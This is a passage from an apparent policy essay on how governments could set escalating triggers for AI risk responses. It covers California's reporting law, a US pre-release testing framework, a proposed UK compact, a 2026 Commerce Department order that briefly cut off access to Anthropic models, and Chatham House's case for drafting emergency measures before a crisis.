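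The law comes closest to handling probabilities in another provision, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers can submit these confidentially to Cal OES, the emergency services office. Such an assessment could contain a forecast, and the state could tie the first of several escalating responses to it, for example a meeting within a week whenever a developer's own estimate passes 1%, but the law has no such rule.

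Much of what the state learns will reach the public late. The office's first report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). This is partly by design. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law as a way to avoid the risk of entrenching bad policy by regulating too early or leaving people exposed by regulating too late. Collecting evidence first is a sensible and easy step, but California has not yet specified what evidence would lead to further action.

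The US voluntary framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. It gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Testers who found something alarming could tell their superiors, but the framework doesn't require the developer to respond. In November the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works, The Information reported, so outsiders can't tell whether any test result would trigger a predetermined action.

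Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the least developed of these channels. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the details are not settled, the drafters could still include three provisions that the other channels lack. These are a right for outsiders to raise an alarm, a deadline for answering it and a statement that a well-supported forecast can be grounds for raising an alarm.

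### A withdrawal in under five hours

Governments can act on AI within a day when one official has the power and wants to use it. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending one of the models a message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

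The trigger was an observed sign. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, according to public reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

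The dispute was largely about e in the threshold rule, the share of the loss that withdrawing Fable would remove. If rival models can do the same damage, that share is very small. Cutting e from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the threshold ten times as high. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government published neither its order nor its reasons at the time. Nobody outside the government could therefore check its estimate.

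Commerce acted quickly because it used an existing power in a new way. It had often sent private letters requiring licences for chip exports, but never one that covered an AI model so broadly. No other agency reviewed the decision, and the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). One of the legal grounds was an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services would benefit. Because this standard is about risk, a forecast could satisfy it more easily than the standards for the other powers described here. But it sets no numerical threshold, so an official could find almost any risk unacceptable.

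Officials then took the steps in the reverse of a sensible order, starting with a complete cutoff. Two weeks later they allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again, and they let Fable return on 1 July (dates from Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). One customer sued to overturn the cutoff order. With a ladder of responses, officials might have limited access to trusted users first and withdrawn the models fully only as a last step.

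The measures Anthropic agreed to afterwards look more like a trigger system. It will give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release, and it will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for how serious a bypass is and a shared plan for responding. If the government adopts the score, it could state in advance which level leads to which step, so a developer could anticipate a withdrawal.

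Speed matters because AI models keep changing while regulators respond. Suppose the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, roughly the pace experts expected in spring 2026. That length would grow by about 5% during California's 15-day reporting period, and by more than half between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and 6 December, when the EU was still assessing the companies' replies. Over the ten months between the date when the Commission first hoped to receive alerts and the panel's appointment, it would grow to about 2.7 times its starting length. An inquiry that takes this long may reach sound conclusions about models that the companies have already replaced, so a regulator needs interim steps that it can take within days and reverse later.

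### Drafting measures before a crisis

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that governments should write such measures now. In its reading of past crises, governments seldom create new kinds of governance and more often quickly adopt plans that already exist. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had a full draft ready years before enough countries wanted an amendment.

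Chatham House says an "off-the-shelf" agreement needs fixed core obligations and language, modular parts that governments can match to the crisis, and existing bodies that are ready to enforce it. Countries could agree on a text without yet agreeing to bring it into force, which would postpone the hardest arguments about burden-sharing and sovereignty. Some measures need no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

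At home, it proposes contingency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, such as demanding data quickly and temporarily restricting a system's operation. It also proposes that developers build in circuit breakers, which block particular dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut a system down. Rehearsals would show whether the people involved know what to do.

Chatham House acknowledges that leaders must still choose to use a prepared plan, and the case of Somalia shows that they may not. The plan may also be for the wrong crisis. Preparing for an AI-designed disease would help little against thousands of AI agents stealing money from banks. This is a reason to prefer preparing measures that many crises would need, such as a rule for obtaining a company's records.

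Automatic emergency powers are harder to justify because a leader could use them to seize power. A leader who wanted emergency authority over AI companies could pressure the agency that runs the forecaster, or commission an alarming test, and claim that the conditions had been met. Chatham House asks for judicial limits, scrutiny and transparency, but these have to operate while the powers are in force. A safer design would let a forecast start only minor, reversible steps, require a body outside the executive to confirm the forecast, and end any restriction after, say, 14 days unless the legislature votes to renew it. The legislature and the courts should receive the alarm at the same time as the government, so that ministers cannot hide a genuine warning or invent one unnoticed.
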